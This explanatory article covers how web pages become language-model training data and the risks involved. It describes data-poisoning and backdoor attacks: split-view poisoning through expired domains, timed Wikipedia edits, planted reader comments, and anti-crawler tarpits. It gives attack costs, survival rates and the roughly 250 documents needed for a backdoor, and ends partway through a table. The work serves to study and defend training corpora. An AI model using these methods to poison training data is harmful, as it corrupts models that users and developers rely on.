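# Training AI models on unverified web data: contamination, adversarial pages and distribution shift

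## How web pages become training data

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote for purposes other than training AI. In *pretraining*, the first and largest training stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, its *corpus*. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on smaller, selected datasets to turn it into an assistant. Public web pages make up most of the text in the corpora that researchers have published. These pages are *unverified data*, meaning that no trusted person or procedure has checked whether they are true or where they came from.

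There are too many web pages for people to check by hand. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built Dolma 3, the corpus behind its open Olmo 3 models, starting from 252.6 billion documents. Reading them at one per second would take about 8,000 years. Developers instead run a *curation pipeline*, a fixed sequence of programs that extract the text from each page, discard most of it and set how often the model will see the rest.

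### One page on its way into the corpus

The owner of a hypothetical houseplant site writes in an article that a poinsettia will kill any cat that chews it. This is almost certainly false, since the sap irritates the mouth and stomach but rarely causes serious poisoning. The page also contains a menu, a cookie notice, an advertisement and a dozen reader comments. The counts for Dolma 3 give an idea of the page's chances of becoming training data.

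| Step | What the programs measure | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Position and markup of text on the page | 252.6 billion |
| Rules and language identification | Address, length, symbols, repetition, English | 38.7 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | Identical text | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | Overlap in short word sequences | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | Long strings that recur | 9.7 billion |
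| Quality scoring and mixing | Resemblance to sample texts, topic | 3.15 billion |

A crawler first has to fetch the page. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Developers trained at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 on filtered versions of the archive, according to a Mozilla Foundation count on Common Crawl's *About* page. Commercial developers still use it. Microsoft had promised that its MAI models were trained only on clean, licensed data, but its technical paper lists Common Crawl among the sources, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data*.

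Common Crawl's crawler skips any site whose owner blocks it through robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers, and takes a sample from the rest. Replying to a question from Allison (2024) on the archive's mailing list, in *URL seeds?*, Common Crawl's Sebastian Nagel explained that each registered domain gets a quota set by its harmonic centrality, a measure of how close a site lies to the core of the web's network of links. The archive generally holds a random subset of each site's pages, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The crawl announced in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. So the houseplant page gets in partly by luck and partly because other sites link to its domain, and people link to inaccurate pages as readily as to accurate ones.

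Common Crawl does not try to clean what it collects and leaves that work to whoever builds the corpus. For instance, it deliberately keeps hate speech because some of its users study it. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) also warned that the archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it.

That work begins with text extraction. A page arrives as HTML, the code that a browser turns into a layout, and a program has to separate the article from everything around it. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found too many menus and stock phrases left in it. They were building FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion *tokens* (words or parts of words). They extracted their own text from the raw pages, then trained otherwise identical models of 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model)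 on 28 billion tokens of each version. The model trained on their own extraction was clearly better. A good extractor drops the menu and the cookie notice from the houseplant page and keeps the article. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that reader comments mostly stay in too.

The next step is to filter pages by rules. In Dolma 3, limits on document length alone removed about 40% of the starting pool. Rules about symbols removed another 22%, and rules about repetition within a document removed 12.5%. A list of blocked addresses, mostly spam and adult sites, removed less than 1%. These rules catch many empty pages, keyword lists and shopping-cart fragments, but they let through a short, fluent article about poinsettias.

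Language identification uses a small classifier to score how likely each document is to be in English. Both Dolma 3 and FineWeb keep documents that score at least 0.65. How much this step removes depends on when it runs. FineWeb's builders ran it early, and only about 40% of all documents passed, according to *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual successor. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that 48% of documents were left after this step in an older English corpus. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues put the slow English filter near the end of the rules, where it removed only 2.4% of the pool, presumably because earlier rules had already removed most pages in other languages.

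Filtering Dolma 3's roughly 250 billion web documents cost about $11,300 in rented computing, or about 22 million documents per dollar. Cost is a large part of why the filters measure things like symbol counts instead of checking claims, such as whether poinsettias kill cats, which would be too expensive at that scale.

Then the duplicates go. Two thirds of the documents that had survived the rules were exact copies of others, and a program finds those by comparing short fingerprints of the text. Near-copies take more work. FineWeb's builders used MinHash, a method that breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. If all eight fingerprints in any one group agree, the two documents count as duplicates. For two documents that share a fraction *s* of their sequences, the chance of a match is

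1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

which comes to about 5% at *s* = 0.5, 77% at *s* = 0.75 and more than 99.9% at *s* = 0.9. Pages that differ only in a header nearly always match, and pages that merely share a subject nearly always escape.

Removing more duplicates doesn't always produce a better model. When Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots at once, they were left with 4 trillion tokens and a model barely better than one trained on the data with its duplicates. In one of the oldest snapshots, the tenth they had kept was worse than the nine tenths they had thrown away, with more advertising and more incoherent lists of keywords. Pages that recur across crawls are often worth keeping. They settled on removing near-copies within each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens before the last filters. Ettinger and colleagues instead removed copies across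 the whole collection, then later repeated documents with high quality scores.

Those scores come from a *learned quality classifier*, which is trained on examples of wanted and unwanted text rather than given a rule with a threshold that somebody wrote down. For Dolma 3, the wanted examples were collections of questions with answers, a forum of plain-language explanations and chats between users and AI assistants, and the unwanted ones were a sample of ordinary web text. The score therefore measures how much more a page resembles the first group than the second. FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, defines quality as educational value. Its builders had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, rate pages on that basis, trained a classifier on the ratings and kept pages with a score of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). The ratings were themselves unverified.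 An article on poinsettias can score well or badly under either scheme, but the false sentence in it does not lower the score merely by being false.

Mixing is the last step. Ettinger and colleagues sorted Dolma 3's web pages into 24 topics and, within each topic, into 20 tiers of quality. To choose the topic proportions, they trained many tiny models, of 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures. They then fitted a formula that predicts test performance from the mixture and picked the mixture with the best predicted performance. The share of science and software pages went up a lot. Within each topic, they dropped the bottom 40% of pages by quality score and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

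No step in this sequence checks whether a statement is true. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran deliberately wrong text and code through four reproduced pipelines and concluded that curation selects documents for their format without checking whether the content is correct. Developers do, however, choose between versions of a pipeline by training models on the output and comparing their test scores, and some of those tests reward factual knowledge. FineWeb's builders, for example, used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. A filter that systematically removed accurate chemistry would probably have lowered the scores. But these comparisons assess the corpus as a whole, and only in subjects the tests cover, so they don't catch errors on individual pages.

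### What the finished corpus is made of

Measured by number of documents, open training corpora come almost entirely from web crawls. Common Crawl supplies 9.67 billion of the 9.97 billion documents available for Dolma 3, or 97%. Graf and colleagues point out that it also supplies all of FineWeb and all of DCLM, another widely used open corpus. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks account for 0.067% of Dolma 3's documents, roughly 1,400 times fewer than Common Crawl. People who worry about false text in training data often think first of vandalised encyclopaedia articles, and Graf and colleagues complain that much of the research has also focused on Wikipedia.

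Academic papers are longer than most web pages, so they make up a somewhat larger share of the data when it is measured in tokens rather than documents. In the mixture used to train Olmo 3, ordinary Common Crawl pages made up 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and program code 6.9%. Another 2.6% came from mathematical web pages, which were also taken from Common Crawl but processed differently to preserve the notation.

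These figures are for open corpora. Companies with closed models seldom publish theirs, and Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as closely guarded trade secrets. Outsiders therefore cannot say precisely how much of a leading commercial model's training text came from the open web.

### Learning without labels

Pretraining does not need people to label the data, as training a program to recognise cats in photographs once did. The training program shows the model the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the token that comes next on the page serves as the answer. This happens at every position in every document. Because the answers come from the text itself, pretraining can use trillions of tokens, and no one has to check whether the answers are right.

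The *loss* for each exercise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token on the page. A guess counts as correct if it matches the page. The loss is near zero for a confident correct guess and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss.

Suppose the sentence "For a cat, eating a poinsettia is usually…" appears on many pages, that it ends in "deadly" on 70% of them (answer A) and in "harmless" on 30% (answer B), and that nothing earlier on the page gives a hint which ending will follow. If the model gives A the probability *q*, its average loss is

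*L*(*q*) = −0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.7, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.611 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The loss is 0.693 if the model splits the probability evenly and 0.765 if it gives A 90%. If it gives 90% to B, the answer much nearer the truth, the loss is 1.643, more than twice the minimum, so training would push the model away from that answer and back to 70/30. All these numbers would be the same if poinsettias really did kill cats.

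In general, the average loss equals the entropy of the data, which is a fixed amount of unavoidable surprise, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the data. Only the divergence can shrink, and it reaches zero when the predictions match the proportions in the data.

If real veterinary sites nearly always have "harmless" and gift-shop blogs nearly always have "deadly", a model can lower its loss further by learning which ending goes with which kind of page. It may indirectly learn something about reliability this way, and post-training can then favour answers in the style of the better sources. But the model has still only learned which claims appear on which kinds of page, so a false claim that veterinary sites also repeated would look like a well-sourced fact.

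The proportions that matter are those in the finished corpus, after deduplication and quality weighting. Suppose 100 pages of equal length discuss poinsettias, 70 making claim A and 30 making claim B, and 40 of the A pages are copies of one magazine article. Removing the duplicates leaves 31 A pages and 30 B pages, so the best prediction for A drops from 70% to 51%. If ten of the B pages then land in the top quality tier because of their writing style and appear seven times each, the corpus has 31 A pages and 90 B pages, and the best prediction for A falls to 26%. If ten of the A pages had scored well instead, it would have risen to 75%.

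### Four ways the data can be wrong

*Planted text*, also called poison, is text that someone puts on the web or into a dataset to change a model trained on it. One aim is a *backdoor*, a behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Other aims are to make the model favour a product or perform worse. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Some of these tools serve endless generated pages, and others serve plausible text with deliberate errors. The researchers found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in FineWeb. The risk to a defender depends first on the *inclusion probability*, the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in the finished corpus. Graf and colleagues put this at about 0.13% for planted reader comments.

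A *shared slant* can arise without anyone planning it. Many pages lean the same way because their writers copied from each other, had the same interests or used the same tools, and the model reproduces the slant as faithfully as it would a fact. The poinsettia myth is a small example, and AI-written text may become a larger one. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes an analysis that ran a detector over sampled Common Crawl pages. Of the July 2026 pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, 35% showed signs of AI authorship. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and detectors make mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, if a handful of models helped to write a third of the new web, any bias those models have in common will appear on millions of sites whose owners never spoke to one another. Checking pages one at a time won't reveal the bias, since each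 page looks ordinary on its own.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use, and it can occur even when every page is accurate. One possible cause is news publishers opting out of web crawls. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Common Crawl's register of website owners who have asked it not to crawl their sites includes the BBC, the Financial Times, the Associated Press and Reuters, and that one trade association's entry covers more than 900 news sites. (Publishers dispute how thoroughly Common Crawl has removed their older articles.) A model trained on the remaining pages may see much commentary about the news but little reporting, and then be used in a newsroom. Developers can correct for part of such a gap with importance weights, which make under-represented kinds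 of document count for more.

*Test contamination* occurs when training data includes test questions, their answers or close variants of either. A model that has seen this material can get a high score that misleads its developers about what it can do. Ettinger and colleagues cite an example from research on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good answers. In models whose earlier training data included the test material, rewards unrelated to correctness appeared to work as well as rewards for correct answers. The models seemed to be learning to reason, but they were partly recalling what they had memorised.

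One page can have several of these faults at once. A forum post that contains an exam question with a wrong answer contaminates a test, and if the author posted it to mislead models, it is also planted text. These faults need different remedies. Removing a single document can prevent the harm from planted text or make a test valid again, but it won't correct a slant that ten thousand documents share. Removing documents also can't supply the kinds of page that the crawl never collected.

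### Training on a page or reading it at use

Assistants also read the web while they answer. If a user asks about cats and poinsettias, a chatbot with a search tool may fetch a houseplant page that contains an error and add its text to the *prompt*, the input that the model works from. The error can then make the answer wrong. But the page doesn't change the model's parameters or carry over to the next user's conversation, and the developer can show the user the source or block the site the same day.

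Training on the page changes the model's parameters by a minute amount, along with the changes from billions of other pages. The effect carries over into every later conversation, usually with no link back to the source, and the model has no entry for the houseplant site that somebody could delete. Graf and colleagues note that repairing a model after planted text has entered its pretraining data may require retraining it from scratch.

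Developers may search for pages to train a model on, or a chatbot may search for pages to read while it answers. In *retrieval-based selection*, developers search a corpus for documents that resemble examples of a task and then train the model on them. The search is much like a chatbot's, but training on the documents changes the model's parameters.

A site owner who lets in a crawler so that AI assistants can find and cite a page may be supplying training text in the same visit, because some crawlers collect pages for both purposes. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that AI training accounted for 52% of the crawler requests that the network company Cloudflare could identify by purpose in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. More than 36% came from crawlers that combine training with search or with fetching pages for AI agents. Cloudflare sells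 tools for blocking crawlers, so it has an interest in the subject.

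## Keeping planted text out of the corpus

Planted text can affect a model only if it is on a page when someone copies that page into a dataset and is still in the document after curation. Developers can therefore try to control the copying, the filtering or both. All of these defences also discard some good data, and researchers have measured the loss in only a few cases.

### Pages that change after someone has chosen them

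Much early research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could edit the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues asked how an attacker would get material into it. They started with image datasets, which maintainers often publish as lists of web addresses with captions because sharing the pictures would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. LAION-400M, for example, lists about 400 million images. People who train models on it download the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years after the maintainers made the list.

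Suppose the list includes a photograph from the houseplant site, captioned "poinsettia in a pot". If the owner stops paying for the domain, anyone can register it and put a different picture at the same address. From then on, everybody who downloads the dataset gets the new picture with the old caption. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*, because the maintainer and the downloader see different content at the same address.

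"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" found expired domains in every dataset it checked. About 0.7% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of links to images, were on such domains, as were 6.5% of those in PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, some 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Collecting COYO-700M, a similar list, took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 to buy.

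To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each, answered every image request with an error message and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. To check whether anyone had already done so, they searched for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in a dataset of 3.3 million images, and its new owner was a speculator who served advertisements. They also found nothing malicious in a sample of domains from LAION-400M.

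Wikipedia has a different weakness. Its operators forbid crawling of the live site and instead publish a full snapshot twice a month. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but if the snapshot program copies an article before a bad edit is undone, the edit stays in that snapshot for good. The program copied articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an outsider could predict roughly when it would reach a given article. Carlini and colleagues made no edits, but they estimated from public edit histories that an attacker with good timing could have got a bad edit into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They didn't expect anyone to reach these rates in practice, since Wikipedia can limit how fast people edit and block abusers.

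### What hashes and delays cost

A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of each image next to its address. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any file into a short string of fixed length, which is always the same for the same file. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that gives the same string. The downloading program hashes each file it receives and discards the file if the result differs from the published hash. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets began to publish hashes of their images. The researchers also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. A published hash helps only if the downloading program checks it, and nearly all the download scripts in circulation for two older face datasets ignored the hashes that came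 with them.

Rejecting images whose hashes have changed discards a lot of good data. Carlini and colleagues had kept the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of those images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of what a user could still download. Websites often resize, crop or recompress their pictures, and any of these changes the hash. The search for planted images in this dataset had found nothing malicious, so practically all of the rejected images would have been good data.

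A *perceptual hash* stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, so using one would keep most of those images. But attackers can design a harmful picture to match a perceptual hash. Either kind of hash also shows only that a file is the one the maintainer saw, so a picture that was already wrong at that time will always pass the check.

For Wikipedia, the remedy is to make the snapshot harder to predict or to publish it later. Suppose the program visits the articles in random order over 24 hours, and editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo a bad edit. An attacker who no longer knows when the program will arrive has to hope that it comes during those 2.5 hours. The share of articles that escape is

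1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90

Random order loses almost no data, though it protects less well if the attacker has many accounts and keeps restoring the edit. The alternative is to hold the snapshot for a while and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime before publishing it. On the English Wikipedia, editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would cut the vandalism in the snapshot by a factor of five. The published encyclopaedia would be slightly older, and the delay helps least on pages that few people watch, such as obscure articles and those in small languages.

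Neither remedy is easy to apply to a crawl of the whole web. Hashes need a trustworthy first copy to compare with, but Common Crawl's copy of a page is usually the first. A delay helps only if somebody finds and undoes the bad edits, and most websites have nobody who does this. Carlini and colleagues suggest that users of such data could accept a claim only if it appears on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to plant it on all of them. This would make an attack harder, but it would have accepted the poinsettia myth and would offer little protection against a state that runs hundreds of propaganda sites.

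### How often a planted comment gets through

Attackers don't need to own a page to put text on it, because many pages accept comments from strangers. Graf and colleagues developed a method called HALFLIFE to estimate how often such text would reach a finished corpus. It splits the inclusion probability into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

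The first factor is the chance that a crawled page lets outsiders add text. The second is the chance that text added to such a page survives extraction, and the third is the chance that it then gets past the filters. Most earlier work on poisoning left out the last two factors.

For the first factor, the researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl archive for signs of comment software. To study the others without posting on real websites, they set up WordPress, the most common comment platform, on their own machines and checked that comments appeared in the page's code. Then they replaced the comments on archived pages with test texts of about 37 words each and ran the pages through the tools that made Dolma 3.

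| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all crawled pages still in |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment is in the extracted text | 71.9% | 2.44% |
| Document passes the rules | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Document passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Document passes the quality score | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The last three stages multiply to 0.055, so the chance that an attempt on a random page gets a document into the corpus is 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%. Some experiments have installed a backdoor with 250 documents. An attacker who tried pages at random would have to try roughly 190,000 (250/0.0013) to get that many into the corpus.

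The figure of 190,000 pages may reassure a developer more than it should. More than 96% of those pages have no comments, so an attacker would skip them and be left with a little over 6,000. But many sites accept comments only from people with an account. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, about 23% of the pages with comments accepted posts without an account, though the totals in that count don't match those in the main one. If an attacker can use only those pages, the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%, and the number of pages to try at random rises to more than 800,000. Spam filters on the sites' servers, which can't be seen in archived pages, would lower the attacker's chances further.

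The English filter also has a large effect on this estimate, although it isn't a defence and a developer who wanted a multilingual corpus wouldn't use it. The figures come from one pipeline, and commercial developers' crawlers may visit different pages from Common Crawl's. Developers can make their own estimates by passing marked documents through their pipelines.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but to reach it an attacker would have to try to plant text on every page in the crawl.

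The planted text itself had little effect on the filters' decisions. Of the comments that reached the filters, 7.2% of real ones and 5.5% of planted ones survived, a difference that Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. Both results make sense if a comment's survival depends mostly on the rest of its page. The filters score whole documents, and a few dozen words under a long article don't change the score much.

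Advertisements failed as a way to plant text at the extraction stage, although ad networks also put strangers' words on other people's pages. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Nearly 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run them.

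The researchers then fetched 10,000 of the pages again with a crawler that does run scripts. Most of the slots now had something in them, but three quarters of the slots held it in a separate frame that the browser isolates from the rest of the page. Text appeared directly in 5.6% of the slots, and all of it was suggested links from Google or stray program code rather than text from advertisers. Ad networks built these frames to keep advertisers and publishers apart, but corpus builders benefit from them too. The result doesn't cover sponsored articles or other advertisements that a publisher puts into the page itself.

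### Tools that feed crawlers bad text

Zhang and colleagues studied three tools that website owners use against AI crawlers. Nepenthes and Iocaine are *crawler tarpits*, which use up a crawler's time and bandwidth with endless generated pages. Poison Fountain is a web service that supplies new faulty text and code on every request. Site owners configure their servers to send suspected AI crawlers to it.

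The people who use such tools want to make crawling costly or training data unreliable. Zhang and colleagues place them in a wider protest against AI companies, in which artists object to the imitation of their style, the use of their work without consent and the loss of their jobs. Of 3,312 Reddit posts that described action against AI, only 4.6% were about poisoning, while many more discussed altering images so that models learn badly from them. Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the Reddit community devoted to the service.

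Tarpits waste a crawler's time. Zhang and colleagues ran the tarpit Iocaine on their own machine next to an ordinary site with pages of similar size. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. When they stopped it after 1,500 requests in the tarpit, it still had 5,053 addresses to visit. Such a crawl ends only when it reaches a limit set by the crawler's operator, such as Common Crawl's quota for each domain.

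Even the tools' supporters disagree about whether the tools affect models. Zhang and colleagues found 43 Reddit discussions with testable claims about the tools. In 16, people expected training-data filters to remove the tools' output, and in 11 they expected it to pass. In four, people doubted that the output would reach a corpus at all, and in one they asserted that it does.

The researchers looked up eight public web addresses in Common Crawl that Reddit users had named as serving generated text, and found output from three of them. These three accounted for 564 distinct documents, all in the six crawls from January to June 2026. Nepenthes generated 495 of the documents, a tarpit built by a blogger generated 55, and Poison Fountain generated 14. The tools' own developers ran all three addresses. The other five addresses contributed nothing, for reasons such as blocking AI crawlers or returning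 only error messages. One of these five was the only independent installation of Poison Fountain in the sample. The count excludes 4,353 documents of tool output from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post had named those sites.

Even with those included, the total is under 5,000 documents. If the six crawls were each about as large as the one from August 2026, they contained nearly 13 billion pages in total. The documents are a negligible share of that, but the harm from planted text depends on more than its share.

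The single page in FineWeb came from the Nepenthes tarpit. It was nonsense about the Red Sox and the Dutch, which FineWeb's language filter had scored as English with 98.5% confidence. Common Crawl had captured 36 Nepenthes pages in the two 2025 crawls that Zhang and colleagues searched. Their copy of FineWeb's pipeline kept 3.0% of archived Nepenthes pages, so about one of the 36 should have reached FineWeb, and one did. One page is weak evidence, but the match suggests that the laboratory estimates of survival are roughly right.

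### Filters judge the form of a document

Tarpit pages are mostly gibberish, so a reader would spot them quickly. Poison Fountain's output is harder to recognise. Three members of Zhang's team read 322 of its documents, looking for functions that don't exist, misuse of real ones, false facts and broken logic. They found at least one such defect in 66.5% of the code samples and 69.6% of the texts. One sports report, for example, was about a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros. They found nothing wrong in about a third of the documents, so the service doesn't reliably produce poisoned output.

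Next they ran the code through a copy of the pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of open models for programming. The pipeline kept 93.6% of the Poison Fountain code, against 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub, the largest public site for sharing programs. Among the audited samples, 66.5% were defective before filtering and 65.2% after, so the pipeline was almost useless for telling good code from bad.

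StarCoder2's builders took their code from public repositories, not web pages, so the bad code matters only if somebody uploads it to a repository. At least one other tool already automates such uploads. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a model on any of the bad code, so nobody yet knows how much harm it would do.

Whether planted text survived depended heavily on the pipeline. The researchers rebuilt the pipelines for FineWeb, DCLM and C4, an older open corpus also drawn from Common Crawl.

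| Text | Kept by FineWeb | Kept by C4 | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages, generated from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

Poison Fountain text passes the filters at a higher rate than real web pages, mostly because only 28.1% of the unfiltered web pages were in English. Of the pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2% and C4's kept 46.8%. FineWeb's pipeline therefore removes a larger share of Poison Fountain text than of ordinary English pages, while C4's removes about the same share of both.

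FineWeb's pipeline filters out Poison Fountain text by accident. A single rule about the form of the text accounted for 97.2% of the removals, and the same rule removes an even larger share of real technical documentation. The pipeline kept only 0.3% of the genuine manuals that the researchers ran through it. A developer who relied on this rule to stop Poison Fountain would also lose nearly all the technical documentation on the web. DCLM's pipeline kept almost no Poison Fountain text, but it also discarded nearly 99% of the documents that FineWeb's builders had chosen to keep.

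Other tests supported the same conclusion. The blogger's tarpit serves text as meaningless as that of Nepenthes, yet 69.1% of its archived pages passed FineWeb's pipeline. Zhang and colleagues built a copy of that tarpit and varied only the form of its pages, and the share that passed FineWeb's pipeline went from almost none to more than 90%. Learned quality classifiers did no better than the rules. DCLM's classifier, run by itself, scored 42.6% of the Poison Fountain text above its threshold, but only 11.2% of real English pages from the crawl. The researchers also tested three sets of planted examples that earlier experiments had shown to change a model. These passed the filters at nearly the same rate as clean versions of the same documents, differing by at most 6.4 percentage points.

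### What a developer can do, and what it would lose

Graf and colleagues suggest changing the text extractor so that it recognises reader comments and either drops them or filters them more strictly than the article. This would affect only about 3.4% of pages, and the articles themselves would stay. But some comments are useful. If a vet had written under the houseplant article that poinsettias rarely do a cat serious harm, an extractor that drops comments would remove the correction and leave the myth in the corpus. Forum pages consist entirely of reader comments, so the extractor would remove all their text. The Dolma 3 team would probably not want that, since they used one forum to teach their classifier what good text looks like. Graf and colleagues didn't measure how much useful text their proposal would remove. It would also do nothing against tarpits and Poison Fountain, where the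 whole page is bad.

Website owners could keep out some planted text, without any loss to the corpus, by requiring an account, limiting how fast people can post or moderating comments more strictly. WordPress runs on 85% of the pages with comments, so changing its default settings would help a lot, but AI developers can't make that change themselves.

Developers can use *provenance*, the record of where a document came from. A developer might give half weight to pages on which anyone can post without an account. An attacker would then need about twice as many planted pages for the same exposure, but the developer would also halve the weight of any good text on those pages. This isn't worth doing if planted text is rare, because nearly all of the lost weight would belong to honest bloggers. The loss would be worst in languages with little text online, where Graf and colleagues think an attacker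 could most easily supply a large share of the corpus.

Using provenance only to block addresses known to serve bad text takes much less work. People had openly discussed all three of the addresses in Zhang's main count on Reddit, so a developer could have blocked them and lost almost nothing. A blocklist would miss addresses that nobody had discussed publicly. It also works poorly for sites that send only crawlers to Poison Fountain. These sites show human visitors real articles at the same address, so blocking it would also keep those articles out of later crawls.

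A developer could apply something like Wikipedia's delay to the open web by comparing each page with its copies in earlier crawls. Graf and colleagues propose treating a page as riskier if users have added text to it since the last crawl. The developer could hold back such text until it has stayed up for some months, in the hope that a moderator would have deleted anything malicious by then. The comparison could also expose Poison Fountain, whose pages are different at every visit, but it would flag legitimate pages that change often, such as newspaper front pages. Filtering this way would keep recent discussion and breaking news out of the corpus. And since Common Crawl takes a fresh sample of each site's pages in each crawl, many pages have no earlier copy to compare with, and the developer would have to either trust or discard them all.

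Some developers already have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested whether this rewriting also removes planted text. Only 6.7% of the trigger phrases that backdoors depend on survived. But 65.3% of false claims that one product was better than another survived in the new wording, as one would expect from a faithful paraphrase.

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers also check the content itself by verifying facts, testing how programs behave and confirming that the functions a program calls exist. The last check is the easiest to automate, but here it would have flagged real code more often than planted code. In a sample of curated code from real projects, 10.0% of the files contained references to outside code that the checker couldn't resolve, against 3.0% of the Poison Fountain files. A cruder method, which compared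 names in the code with a list of known ones, wrongly flagged 61.5% of genuine names as made up, because real programs use many names that aren't known outside their own project.

Language models can read for meaning, so Zhang and colleagues gave six of them the same instructions as the human auditors. They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Kimi K2, an open model from China, did best. It agreed with the human majority on 80% of the documents. But it called 59.6% of them defective and the humans called 68.0% defective, so two raters who flagged documents at random at those rates would already agree on

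0.596 × 0.680 + 0.404 × 0.320 ≈ 0.53

of them. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.53)/(1 − 0.53), or about 0.57. The worst model scored 0.16. The three humans reached 0.92 among themselves, on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Three of the models came close to the right overall rate of defects but flagged different documents, so a developer could perhaps use them to estimate how much of a source is bad, though not to decide which pages to delete.

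The six models didn't include the strongest ones available in 2026, which might well do better but would also cost more. At a hundredth of a cent per document, checking the 9.7 billion web documents left in Dolma 3 after deduplication would cost about $970,000, while all of the ordinary filtering cost around $11,300. Developers could instead check only the pages that the final mixture repeats, since a planted page among them could appear up to seven times.

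## How much planted text it takes to change a model

Some planted text will get past any practical filter, so developers also need to know how much of it a model can take in before its behaviour changes. Researchers have measured this amount as a share of the corpus and as a number of documents. For one model and one corpus, either figure can be calculated from the other, but the two measures have different implications for larger corpora. If the corpus is ten times as large, an attacker needs ten times as much text if the share matters, but no more than before if the number matters, and has more pages in which to plant it.

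### A fixed number is a shrinking share

Suppose that *N* planted documents, each *t* tokens long, end up in a corpus of *D* tokens. Their share of it is

*N* × *t* / *D*

Developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to use 20 tokens per parameter. Doubling the model's size then doubles the number of training tokens, *D*, and halves the share that comes from a fixed set of documents. The table shows this share for 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all.

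| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share of 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
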